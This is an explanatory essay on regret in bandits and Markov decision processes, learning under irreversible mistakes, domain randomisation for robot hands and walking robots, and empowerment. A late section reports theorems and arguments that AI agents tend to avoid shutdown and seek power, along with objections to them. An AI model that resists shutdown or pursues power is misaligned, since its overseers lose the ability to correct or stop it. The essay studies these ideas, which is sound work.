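Regret compares a player only with the best fixed choice, so a player with low regret can still earn much less than was possible. Suppose one machine pays 1 in odd rounds and the other pays 1 in even rounds. Over $T$ rounds, always pulling the same machine earns $T/2$, while starting with the first machine and switching every round earns $T$. A player with no regret may therefore have earned only half of what was available. She could fix this by adding "switch every time" to the strategies in Hedge, but she would have to think of it first. Her result depends on which strategies she lists, just as the result of robust decision making depends on which futures are listed.

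The benchmark can also be too demanding. Suppose every strategy wins or loses by the toss of a fair coin. Nobody can expect to lose fewer than half the rounds, but with many strategies one of them will have done better by luck, and regret compares the player with that one. For large numbers of rounds and strategies, the lucky strategy's margin is almost exactly $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, so no rule can improve on Hedge's bound. Some of the regret in that bound is therefore a loss that even a wiser player could not have avoided.

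Regret becomes ambiguous when an opponent reacts. For example, a shop might have a rival that starts with a high price and then copies the shop's price from the day before. The shop earns 3 a day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only the shop charges the low price, it earns 4, and if only the rival does, the shop earns nothing. Over 100 days, a shop that always charges the low price earns 4 on the first day and 1 on each of the others, or 103 in total. No fixed price would have earned more against the prices the rival actually charged, so the regret is zero. But if the shop had always charged the high price, the rival would have done so too, and the shop would have earned 300.

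Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the payouts the player saw depended on what she did, so she can't tell from them what another choice would have earned. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) lists how regret grows in the worst case. If the owner sets the payouts without reacting to the player, it grows with $\sqrt{T}$. If she also has to pay each time she changes machines, it grows with $T^{2/3}$. Over a million pulls, ignoring constants, regret is 0.1% of the total in the first case and 1% in the second. Against the worst opponent who reacts, regret grows in proportion to $T$, so its share of the total doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

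### Environments with states

Unlike a slot machine, which stays the same after each pull, a patient changes after a treatment. In an environment with states, each action affects which state the player reaches next, and therefore what she can do and earn there. Learning takes longer because she has to reach a state before she can try anything in it.

The worst-case rate now depends on the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$, and the diameter $D$, which is the average number of steps that the hardest journey between two states takes by the best route. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) restates a result that any learning algorithm can face a regret of the order of

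$$\sqrt{DSAT}.$$

*Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) presents an algorithm that reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors. Like UCB, it is optimistic about whatever it has tried least. With 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 50, the rate gives a loss of about 22% over a million steps. Reducing that to 0.3%, the figure for ten slot machines over a million pulls, would take about 5 billion steps.

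In a fixed environment of this kind, regret can again grow with only the logarithm of time, but the constant in front may be huge. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that the constant in the best possible rate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{SA\,D^3}{g^2},$$

where $g$ measures how far the best policy is ahead of the others. For the same example with $g=0.1$, that is 12.5 billion. The paper suggests that the ceiling could be lowered to the order of $SAD^2/g$, which would still be 25 million. The true constant may be much smaller in a particular environment, but a logarithmic rate alone doesn't show that learning will be quick enough to be useful.

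All of these rates require that the learner can reach every state from every other. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret if some states may be unreachable and the learner has no prior knowledge about this. The learner can do much worse if some states are impossible to leave.

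### Two doors

Suppose a player must go through one of two doors, each of which locks behind her. Behind one she will receive a reward of 1 in every round, and behind the other she will receive nothing. She doesn't know which is which. Her regret over $T$ rounds is $T$ if she picks the wrong door and 0 if she picks the right one.

| | Left door is good | Right door is good |
|---|---|---|
| Choose left | 0 | $T$ |
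| Choose right | $T$ | 0 |
| Toss a coin | $T/2$ | $T/2$ |

If she chooses the left door with probability $q$, her expected regret is $(1-q)T$ in one case and $qT$ in the other, and the larger of these is at least $T/2$. No algorithm can do better, however much computing it uses. She learns everything she needs to know in the first round, but by then it is too late to use it. Playing for longer doesn't help, because her expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

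The town by the lake was nearly in this position, because its first year of pollution under Strategy A could turn the water murky for good. A casino owner who reacts to the player's choices could also make a first mistake permanent, by switching off every machine after a wrong first pull.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, which takes the two-door example from earlier work by Marcus Hutter, gives a condition, called recoverability, that rules out such traps. An environment is recoverable if a player who switches to the best policy after a long period of acting as badly as possible can still earn nearly as much from then on as if she had followed the best policy all along. In a recoverable environment, a learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, under some further conditions on the learner and on how it values the future. Small regret therefore depends on being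 able to repeat the choice and recover from mistakes. A country deciding whether to risk the Atlantic circulation can do neither, unlike an advertiser testing headlines.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) and review how researchers get around it. Most assume the learner can recover from any error, or that someone resets it periodically. Some measure regret only from the learner's current position, so a player who has gone through the wrong door counts as successful because nothing she does there makes a difference. Others assume the learner knows beforehand which actions are dangerous.

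Plaut and colleagues instead let the learner ask a mentor what to do. It asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that its average regret and the share of rounds in which it asks can both shrink towards zero, even when some mistakes are permanent and there are infinitely many possible situations. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), had shown that a learner could avoid disaster this way, but not that it would also earn high rewards.

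The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on regret grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Ignoring constants, that is about 3% of the total over a million rounds when $n$ is 1, and 53% when $n$ is 10. The method also depends on the learner recognising an unfamiliar situation before it acts, so the proof has to assume that what works in one situation also works in similar ones.

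The mentor supplies the information that the player at the two doors lacked. A surgeon supervising a robot may well have that information from training and from other surgeons' mistakes. But Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's own results, so a learner that follows a mentor's advice to choose the wrong door has zero regret.

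## A robot hand trained in many simulated worlds

A robot with no mentor can still avoid permanent mistakes by learning in a simulator, where dropping a block breaks nothing and thousands of simulated hands can practise at once. But no simulator matches the real robot exactly. A policy (a rule that gives the robot's action in each situation) may depend on the simulator's errors and so fail on the real robot, just as a plan that is optimal for one forecast may fail when that forecast is wrong.

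Engineers have two main remedies. In system identification, they measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match. In domain randomisation, they train one policy in many simulators with different friction, masses, delays and lighting, and hope it also works on the real robot. Each simulator is like one of the possible futures in the sea wall example, and the designers decide which ones to include.

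### Early results, from 2017 and 2018

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that if the training pictures varied enough, the real world would look to the network like one more variation.

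OpenAI soon tried the method on a much harder problem, controlling a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained the hand to turn a block to one requested position after another. In each simulated attempt, they multiplied the masses of the block and the hand's parts by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. They also added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. The real hand then made ten attempts with each policy. An attempt ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds on one turn, or completed 50 turns.

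| Variation in training | Median turns | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13 | 18.8 |
| Everything except physical properties | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.1 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, and the policy trained with full variation had results ranging from 1 to 50. But the best attempt by the policy trained without any variation reached only 6.

The main drawback of this robustness was the extra computing it required. The hand needed about 3 years of simulated practice to learn the task in a single simulator, and about 100 years to do equally well in the varied ones. The method also left a gap between simulation and reality. The policy managed a median of 13 turns on the real hand, compared with 50 in simulation.

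The method also relied on measurement. Andrychowicz and colleagues calibrated their simulator against the real hand and centred many of the ranges on the values they found, so those ranges allowed for errors in a forecast they already had.

### The Rubik's cube

A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) let the computer set the ranges, which people had previously spent months adjusting. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with one simulator calibrated to the real hand. Every so often, it sets one property to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and records how many goals the policy achieves. When it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. It moves the edge outwards if the average is above an upper threshold and inwards if it is below a lower one, so training gets harder only as fast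 as the policy improves.

By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8). The researchers wanted so much variety that the policy couldn't memorise a solution for each simulator and would have to learn to adapt, even if that meant training it in gravity that nobody expected the real hand to meet.

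Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to carry out the moves. In ten attempts at one fixed scramble, the best policy completed at least 15 face rotations 60% of the time and all 26 rotations 20% of the time. No scramble needs more than 26, and very few need that many. These figures are for a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, the rates fell to 20% and 0%.

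A 20% success rate is better than it sounds, because the full sequence also included 17 flips of the whole cube, for a total of 43 steps. If every step were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 96% of the time for the hand to finish 20% of its sequences.

It is harder to say how much of this came from the wider ranges, because the best policy also had months of training on more computers. With two weeks of training each, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 3.8 steps and the one with hand-set ranges 1.8, and neither got halfway. On the easier block task, the same kind of comparison gave 13.3 turns against 2.7. But the researchers hadn't readjusted the hand-set ranges after modifying the hand and the simulator, which matters because the 2018 policy's average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0 on the modified hand. Its training had made it robust to the variations its designers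 had listed, and the modifications evidently went beyond those.

The accuracy lost to robustness is easier to measure in the part of the system that estimated the cube's position from images. Without variation in training, its error in the cube's orientation was 4.0 degrees on simulated images and 128.8 degrees on real ones, about as bad as random guessing. With variation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. Variation therefore added about 2.5 degrees of error when the simulator was right and removed 121 degrees when it wasn't.

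### Why memory helps

A single policy can suit many different worlds if the robot can remember what has just happened. Suppose a walking robot has ten minutes to cover as much ground as it can, on a floor that may be rough or slippery. Striding is fast, but on a slippery floor it causes a fall, which ends the run with a score of −10 metres. Shuffling is slow but works on both floors.

| Policy | Rough floor | Slippery floor | Average |
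|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | 100 | −10 | 45 |
| Shuffle | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Shuffle for one minute, then choose | 94 | 40 | 67 |
| Know the floor in advance | 100 | 40 | 70 |

The third robot senses during the first minute whether its feet slip, and strides for the remaining nine minutes if they don't. On average it finishes 3 metres behind a robot that was given the floor type in advance, while a robot using the best policy without memory finishes 25 metres behind. The third robot gets this close because its first minute is safe and also shows whether the floor is slippery.

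There is good evidence that the robot hand adapted in this way. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that policies without memory completed a median of 3 or 3.5 turns on the real hand, compared with 13 for policies with memory. They ran these tests at different times, so the hand's condition may have changed. In a simulator with no variation, policies with and without memory did equally well, which suggests that memory helped because the simulators differed. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the policy's memory showed in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained it to record this.

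Akkaya and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by interfering with the policy in 10,000 simulated runs. The hand normally got faster with practice, eventually flipping the cube in about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than its first flip took. When they erased the policy's memory partway through a run, the next flip took longer and the hand then sped up again. This slowdown was smaller than the one at the start of a run, so some of the early slowness came from the cube's awkward starting position.

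When the researchers disabled a joint mid-run, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the hand never did quite as well as one whose joint had been disabled from the start. They suggest that the policy may have relied too heavily on what it had already learned, or needed more time.

In the Rubik's cube task, the researchers could predict the cube's size from the memory with more than 80% accuracy, but its mass with only 50% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. They think mass mattered less because the hand turned the cube slowly and deliberately.

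### Training for the worst simulator

Domain randomisation can sound like a version of Wald's rule, which looks only at the worst result of each plan, but its objective is an average. If $V_P^\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in simulator $P$, and $\nu$ is the distribution from which the designers draw simulators, training looks for

$$\max_\pi\ E_{P\sim\nu}\left[V_P^\pi\right].$$

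This is expected utility, with the designers' ranges in the place of a Bayesian's beliefs. Wald's rule has its own counterpart, robust reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with rewards.) Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *ADARL*, give its objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ E_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\mathcal P$ is the set of worlds to guard against. In their work, $\mathcal P$ contains every model within a chosen distance of the best estimate.

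A larger set can lower the guaranteed result but never raise it, because its worst member is at least as bad. Suppose the designers of the walking robot add an icy floor, where even shuffling causes a fall and scores −10. Every way of walking now has a worst score of −10, while standing still scores 0 on all three floors. The max-min robot therefore stands still, and gives up as much as 94 metres on a rough floor because of ice it may never meet. If the designers made the three floors equally likely and trained on the average score, the robot that shuffles and then chooses would score about 41, so it would keep walking. Li and colleagues say that existing robust methods often produce such overcautious policies, and that they also require a lot of computation.

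Memory may not help against a worst case either. On the two original floors, shuffling all the way and shuffling before choosing both guarantee 40 metres, so the max-min rule ranks them equally. In many versions of the problem, the worst-case world can also change at every step. The robot then can't use what it learned about the floor in the first minute to predict the floor in the second, so it should keep shuffling. This is sensible if an opponent can change the floor, but most robots face a floor that stays roughly the same.

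### The gap to a policy made for the real world

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much a randomised policy can lose. They compare it with the best policy for the real environment $P^*$, and define the gap as

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^*_{P^*}-V^\pi_{P^*},$$

where $V^*_{P^*}$ is the most that any policy could earn there. Since that policy would be made by someone who knew the true environment, this is a clairvoyant benchmark.

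Their argument is easiest to follow with $M$ equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality exactly. Suppose some policy would lose at most $C$ in each simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator. Its losses over all $M$ add up to at most $MC$. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the best average performance, so that policy's losses also add up to at most $MC$. Because no loss can be negative, the policy's loss in the real environment is at most $MC$ too.

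The argument also shows a weakness of training on an average. With 100 simulators and a $C$ of 10, the randomised policy could lose nothing in 99 of them and 1,000 in the one that matches the real world.

To find a value for $C$, Chen and colleagues use learning algorithms like those whose regret the slot-machine researchers measured. Over $H$ steps, the gap is then at most of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\ln(MH)},$$

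where $D$ is again the diameter, the time needed for the hardest journey between two states. Because $H$ is under the square root, the loss per step shrinks as the robot runs for longer. If the simulators are clearly different from one another, so that a policy can soon tell which one it is in, the gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$.

The conditions are demanding. Training has to find the best possible policy with memory, and one of the simulators has to match the real world. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out the two locked doors. Without this last condition, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$.

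Even when the conditions hold, the bound may be too loose to be useful. With 100 simulators, a diameter of 50 and a million steps, it is more than 200 times the total reward available (ignoring constants), so it guarantees nothing. The same paper proves that in some sets of simulators every policy loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$, which is about 7% of the total in this example. The true loss in such a set could be anywhere between these two bounds.

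Designers usually draw friction or mass from a continuous range, so there are infinitely many possible simulators and none matches the real world exactly. The bound is then $C$ divided by the share of simulators that are close to the real world, plus a small amount for the mismatch. This gives a mathematical reason not to make the ranges too wide. If designers double the range of each of ten properties, the share of simulators near the real one falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

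Robots also tend to fall outside the theory because most can move a joint by any amount. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds on this gap assume at least that the number of possible actions is finite. OpenAI's hand was an exception because its designers let the policy choose among only 11 movements for each joint.

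### Measuring the robot instead

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares broad randomisation with measurement. A simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and length stands in for a real robot. The score is a total penalty, so values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| At the designer's wrong first guess | −771 |
| Over the whole plausible range, including the true values | −749 |
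| At values estimated from 5 test runs | about −420 |
| At values estimated from 10 test runs | −344 |
| At values estimated from 50 test runs | −337 |

Broad randomisation scored more than 400 points lower than training at the best estimates, and hardly better than training at the wrong guess. Rizvi and Tomar explain that a policy trained for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. But they don't mention giving their policies memory, and without it a policy can't work out which pendulum it is controlling. They also acknowledge that the broad training may have been too short. The test favoured measurement too, because the simulator had exactly the right equations and only two unknown numbers. They expect randomisation to help more when no simulator can match the real machine.

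Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, studied a harder case, a 19-kilogram two-legged walking robot. They tested it with a 15-kilogram load and on a slippery floor, using a second simulator in place of the real world. Five kinds of training gave the following results.

| Training | Success with load | Power with load | Success on slippery floor | Power on slippery floor |
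|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3% | 394 W | 54% | 207 W |
| Wide range | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Wide range, adapting from recent movements | 70% | 134 W | 95% | 64 W |
| At estimated load and friction | 96% | 118 W | 0% | 454 W |
| Narrow range, then retrained for the new conditions | 97% | 88 W | 99% | 55 W |

Although the wide range included both test conditions, training on it produced a robot that walked on its knees to keep its weight low. It stayed stable, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure because it was supposed to walk upright. A policy that inferred the conditions from its recent movements did far better when trained on the same range.

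For the last row, the researchers used about 30 minutes of recorded movement to train a neural network that predicts how the robot will move, then retrained the policy inside that network. Compared with this specialised policy, the adaptive one used 51% more power with the load and 18% more on the slippery floor. This is probably the clearest recent measure of the performance lost by training a robot for many conditions instead of one, even when it can adapt.

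The measurement method did well with the load but failed completely on the slippery floor, because it estimated the friction at 0.89 when it was really 0.25. A plan that relies on a measurement can fail when the measurement is wrong, just as it can with any other forecast. On the real robot, the researchers compared only the narrow-range policy and the retrained one. The narrow-range policy failed all ten trials, while the retrained one succeeded in four out of five with the load and all five on an oiled surface.

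A range can also be too narrow. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid robot's error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on a narrow range, 0.27 on a wide one and 0.20 on a medium one. The best range depends on the robot and the task, so designers have to find it by testing.

Engineers still use randomisation. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varies almost everything about a legged robot, including gravity and the size of its feet. *FADA* (2026) calls the method standard for humanoids, though it complains that too much randomisation makes policies overcautious. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) makes the same complaint, but it exaggerates when it says that the method has therefore fallen out of practice and that teams now prefer careful measurement.

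Others use randomisation more sparingly. *ZEST* (2026), which teaches robots athletic movements, varies their masses only slightly. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid whose ankles were too stiff when it first walked on real ground. Its designers added uneven ground to the simulator for the second half of training, so that the robot could first learn to move well on a flat floor. They chose that variation after watching the real robot, so the choice of what to randomise can also depend on measurement.

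The strongest case for measuring the robot comes from *Towards bridging the gap*, by Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) at ETH Zurich. They hung a robot in the air, moved its legs for 20 to 60 seconds at a time, and adjusted about 49 numbers in the simulator until the simulated legs moved in the same way. They trained policies for more than ten robots without randomising the robots' own dynamics. One of them, ANYmal, used 32% less energy to cover the same distance than with earlier methods. Some of that saving came from a better model of energy use in training, not from avoiding randomisation.

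Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, go further by choosing the test movements that should reveal most about the unknown values. They report beating other methods by 42% to 63% on several tasks. Engineers can also combine the two approaches by using recorded data to set the ranges, a method that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses.

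Even Bjelonic and colleagues vary the ground's friction and shape in training, and push the simulated robot at random. Engineers can measure a robot's legs once, but the robot will walk on many kinds of ground. The same applies to robots that handle objects. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested policies that act on camera images and written instructions, and found that varying the camera's position and the table's height raised real-world success the most. Varying the background, lighting and clutter as well gave the best results. Designers of a robot for many homes have no single table height to measure, so they need a policy that handles the whole range.

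## Keeping options open for goals not yet known

The designers of a household robot may not know how high the tables are, but they know what they want the robot to do. People sometimes have to prepare before they even know their goal, as when a student picks school subjects before choosing a career.

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose a diner is booking a restaurant for next month. She is equally likely to want fish or steak by then, and the dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only one of the two is worth 7 to her on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. If she already knew which dish she would want, the other dish would add nothing.

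In general, if she will have taste $s$ with probability $p(s)$, and item $x$ will then be worth $u_s(x)$, the value of menu $M$ is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x\in M} u_s(x).$$

An extra item can't lower this sum. Kreps also worked in the other direction, showing that under certain conditions people who like larger menus choose as if they were unsure of their future tastes. (Not everyone does like them. A dieter may prefer a restaurant without desserts.)

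Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that in the standard versions of this theory, such choices can't separate people's tastes from their beliefs about them. A diner with a 25% chance of craving fish can rank menus exactly like one with a 50% chance of wanting it half as much. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that a preference for larger menus is also consistent with extreme pessimism about one's future tastes. Preferring flexibility is therefore compatible with both expected utility and something much closer to Wald's rule.

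### Counting the futures within reach

Kreps's formula needs a list of possible tastes. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure called empowerment that needs no such list. They took the idea partly from the board game Othello, where a player who can't tell which move is best benefits from keeping many moves available. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

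Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what its own sensors will later detect. If $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading afterwards, it is

$$\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n}).$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information that the reading provides about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, and here the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensors. An agent that can reliably produce any of $N$ different readings has an empowerment of $\log_2 N$ bits, so an agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same reading has 0 bits.

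For example, an agent on a walled five-by-five grid can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell at each step, and it senses only its position. The table shows how many cells the agent can reach, with its empowerment in brackets.

| Steps | From a corner | From the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (1.58 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) |
| 2 | 6 (2.58 bits) | 13 (3.70 bits) |
| 4 | 15 (3.91 bits) | 25 (4.64 bits) |
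| 8 | 25 (4.64 bits) | 25 (4.64 bits) |

An agent that seeks high empowerment and looks two steps ahead will move from the corner to the centre. If it looks eight steps ahead, it has no reason to move, because it can reach every cell from anywhere in that many steps. The number of steps therefore matters, but the formula doesn't specify it.

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on an unbounded grid. Without the box, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which is 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits by blocking some paths. A box the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also affect where the box ends up. If the agent can't sense the box, being able to push it adds nothing.

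Empowerment treats all distinguishable futures as equally worth having. Ten light switches give an agent 1,024 distinguishable futures, or 10 bits of empowerment, even if it will never care which lights are on. Klyubin and colleagues offered empowerment as a rule of thumb for an agent that doesn't know what to do, all else being equal.

### Why most goals favour the larger branch

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek similar means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, now known as instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent has to stay in operation whether its goal is to fetch coffee or to make paperclips.

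Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the environment as a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment with states, and a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state. They asked what the best policy would usually do if nobody knew the list.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, A. The right branch leads to a junction where the agent can choose between three others, B, C and D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and is patient enough to care only about the reward there.

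Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The best reward is at A in 6 of these and on the right in the other 18. Turning right is therefore optimal for 75% of the assignments, even though B, C and D are not inherently better than A. With 99 end states on the right, the figure would be 99%.

The general proof relies on swapping rewards. Whenever the left branch is strictly better, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes the right branch strictly better. Each assignment that favours the left can therefore be paired with a different one that favours the right, so at most half of the assignments favour the left. The same argument works in larger environments if taking one branch rules out the other and the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that after relabelling some states, the agent could do everything in the larger branch that it could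 do in the smaller. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means at least half of the ways to shuffle any given list of rewards among the states, not counting ties.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward the best policy would earn under the reward list $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and converts the rest into an average per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, its power is 1/2 at A and 3/4 at the junction. Like Kreps's formula, this one averages the value of the best available item over many possible tastes.

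Shutdown is usually a state that an agent cannot leave, so the theorems imply that optimal policies tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. For most ways of assigning rewards, even ones unrelated to the game's real score, the best policy avoids immediate death.

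Seeking power is not always optimal, though. Turner and colleagues give an example where one route leads to a junction with access to three end states, and another leads more directly to two of them. The junction gives the agent more power, but for two thirds of goals the best end state is one of the two that the second route reaches sooner.

### What the count shows about real agents

The original theorems assume an optimal policy, a finite environment and an agent that can see the state it is in. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

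The first assumption matters less than it seems, because in 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to a much broader class of decision-makers, whose choices can be redirected by changing their goals. At the fork, even an agent that always wanted the second-best end state, or the worst, would turn right for 18 of the 24 assignments. But the extended result still requires an agent that chooses by comparing outcomes, which training may not produce. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, which is a reason for caution in applying the theorems to them. Turner also came to see the focus on optimal policies as misleading.

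Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the shuffling itself. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping those two values would produce a robber, but Thorstad didn't avoid becoming one by luck, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and neither does AI training. Turner and colleagues accept that some shuffles may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

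Thorstad's other counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If ten kinds of sheep-counting replace A in the fork, the left branch is best for 10 of every 13 assignments. An agent that chose the branch that is best for the most assignments would then go and count sheep, so the danger would be easy to remove. If a sensible agent would instead treat the ten states as equivalent, the number of states is not a good guide to its choice.

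This is a strong objection to treating 18 out of 24 as a probability. The town had the same problem with its sea wall, when splitting the low rise into nine variants changed the answer.

Tarsney's defence of instrumental convergence avoids some of this trouble by comparing sets of options directly, without relabelling. An agent that survives can usually get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed, simply by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Under Tarsney's assumptions, an agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose survival. If a resource such as money lets an agent improve on every result it could otherwise get, whatever its goal, the agent will almost certainly want the resource and accept some small risk to get it.

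Real choices seldom work this way, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. When the comparison needs relabelling, having more options may make no difference. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can accept the first gamble below or go on to choose between the other two.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept now | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go on, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
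| Go on, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going on offers a relabelled copy of the first gamble plus another gamble. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will accept the first gamble now, and one that prefers outcome 2 will go on, so an agent with random goals is equally likely to do either. The additional gamble helps only agents that would have gone on anyway. Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is real but may predict little, except where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

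An agent that wants more options may not do much harm to get them. Thorstad points out that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, and that an agent could seek power in Turner's sense to save whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that rational agents with random desires lean towards keeping choices open, but argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with.

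Evidence from working agents is harder to interpret than the theorems. In *Active Inference* (2026), an agent whose only aim was to minimise free energy (roughly, to keep its observations unsurprising) became more empowered as it explored, although empowerment wasn't a goal. The study measured the agent's own estimate of its control, so the increase could come from learning about its surroundings as well as from moving to a better position. This is some evidence that agents can gain options as a by-product of other aims, but it doesn't show that they will give up anything to protect those options. According to *The Veto Variable*, whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all is an open empirical question.

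### When to commit

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, which may be different from what it does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the behaviour in the formula to score a state, not to predict what the agent will do. An agent that tried only to maximise its empowerment would walk to the centre of the grid and stay there, even if it learned of a prize in the corner. The optimal agents in Turner's theorems don't have this problem, because each has a goal and keeps options open only as long as doing so helps it achieve that goal.

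An agent that doesn't yet know its goal needs some other reason to stop waiting. Suppose it is at a junction with four exits and can't return after taking one. One exit gives a reward of 1 in every remaining round, and the others give nothing. The agent earns nothing while it waits at the junction, but in each round there it has a chance $h$ of learning which exit it wants.

With $k$ rounds left, guessing is worth $k/4$. Waiting one more round sacrifices an expected reward of 1/4, but with probability $h$ it raises the chance of choosing correctly from 1/4 to 1 for the other $k-1$ rounds. The agent should therefore wait as long as

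$$\tfrac34\,h\,(k-1) > \tfrac14.$$

If $h$ is 1% and the game lasts 100 rounds, the agent should leave as soon as it discovers the right exit, and guess if it still hasn't found it when 34 rounds remain. This strategy scores about 38 on average, compared with 25 for guessing immediately and nothing for keeping all four exits open to the end.

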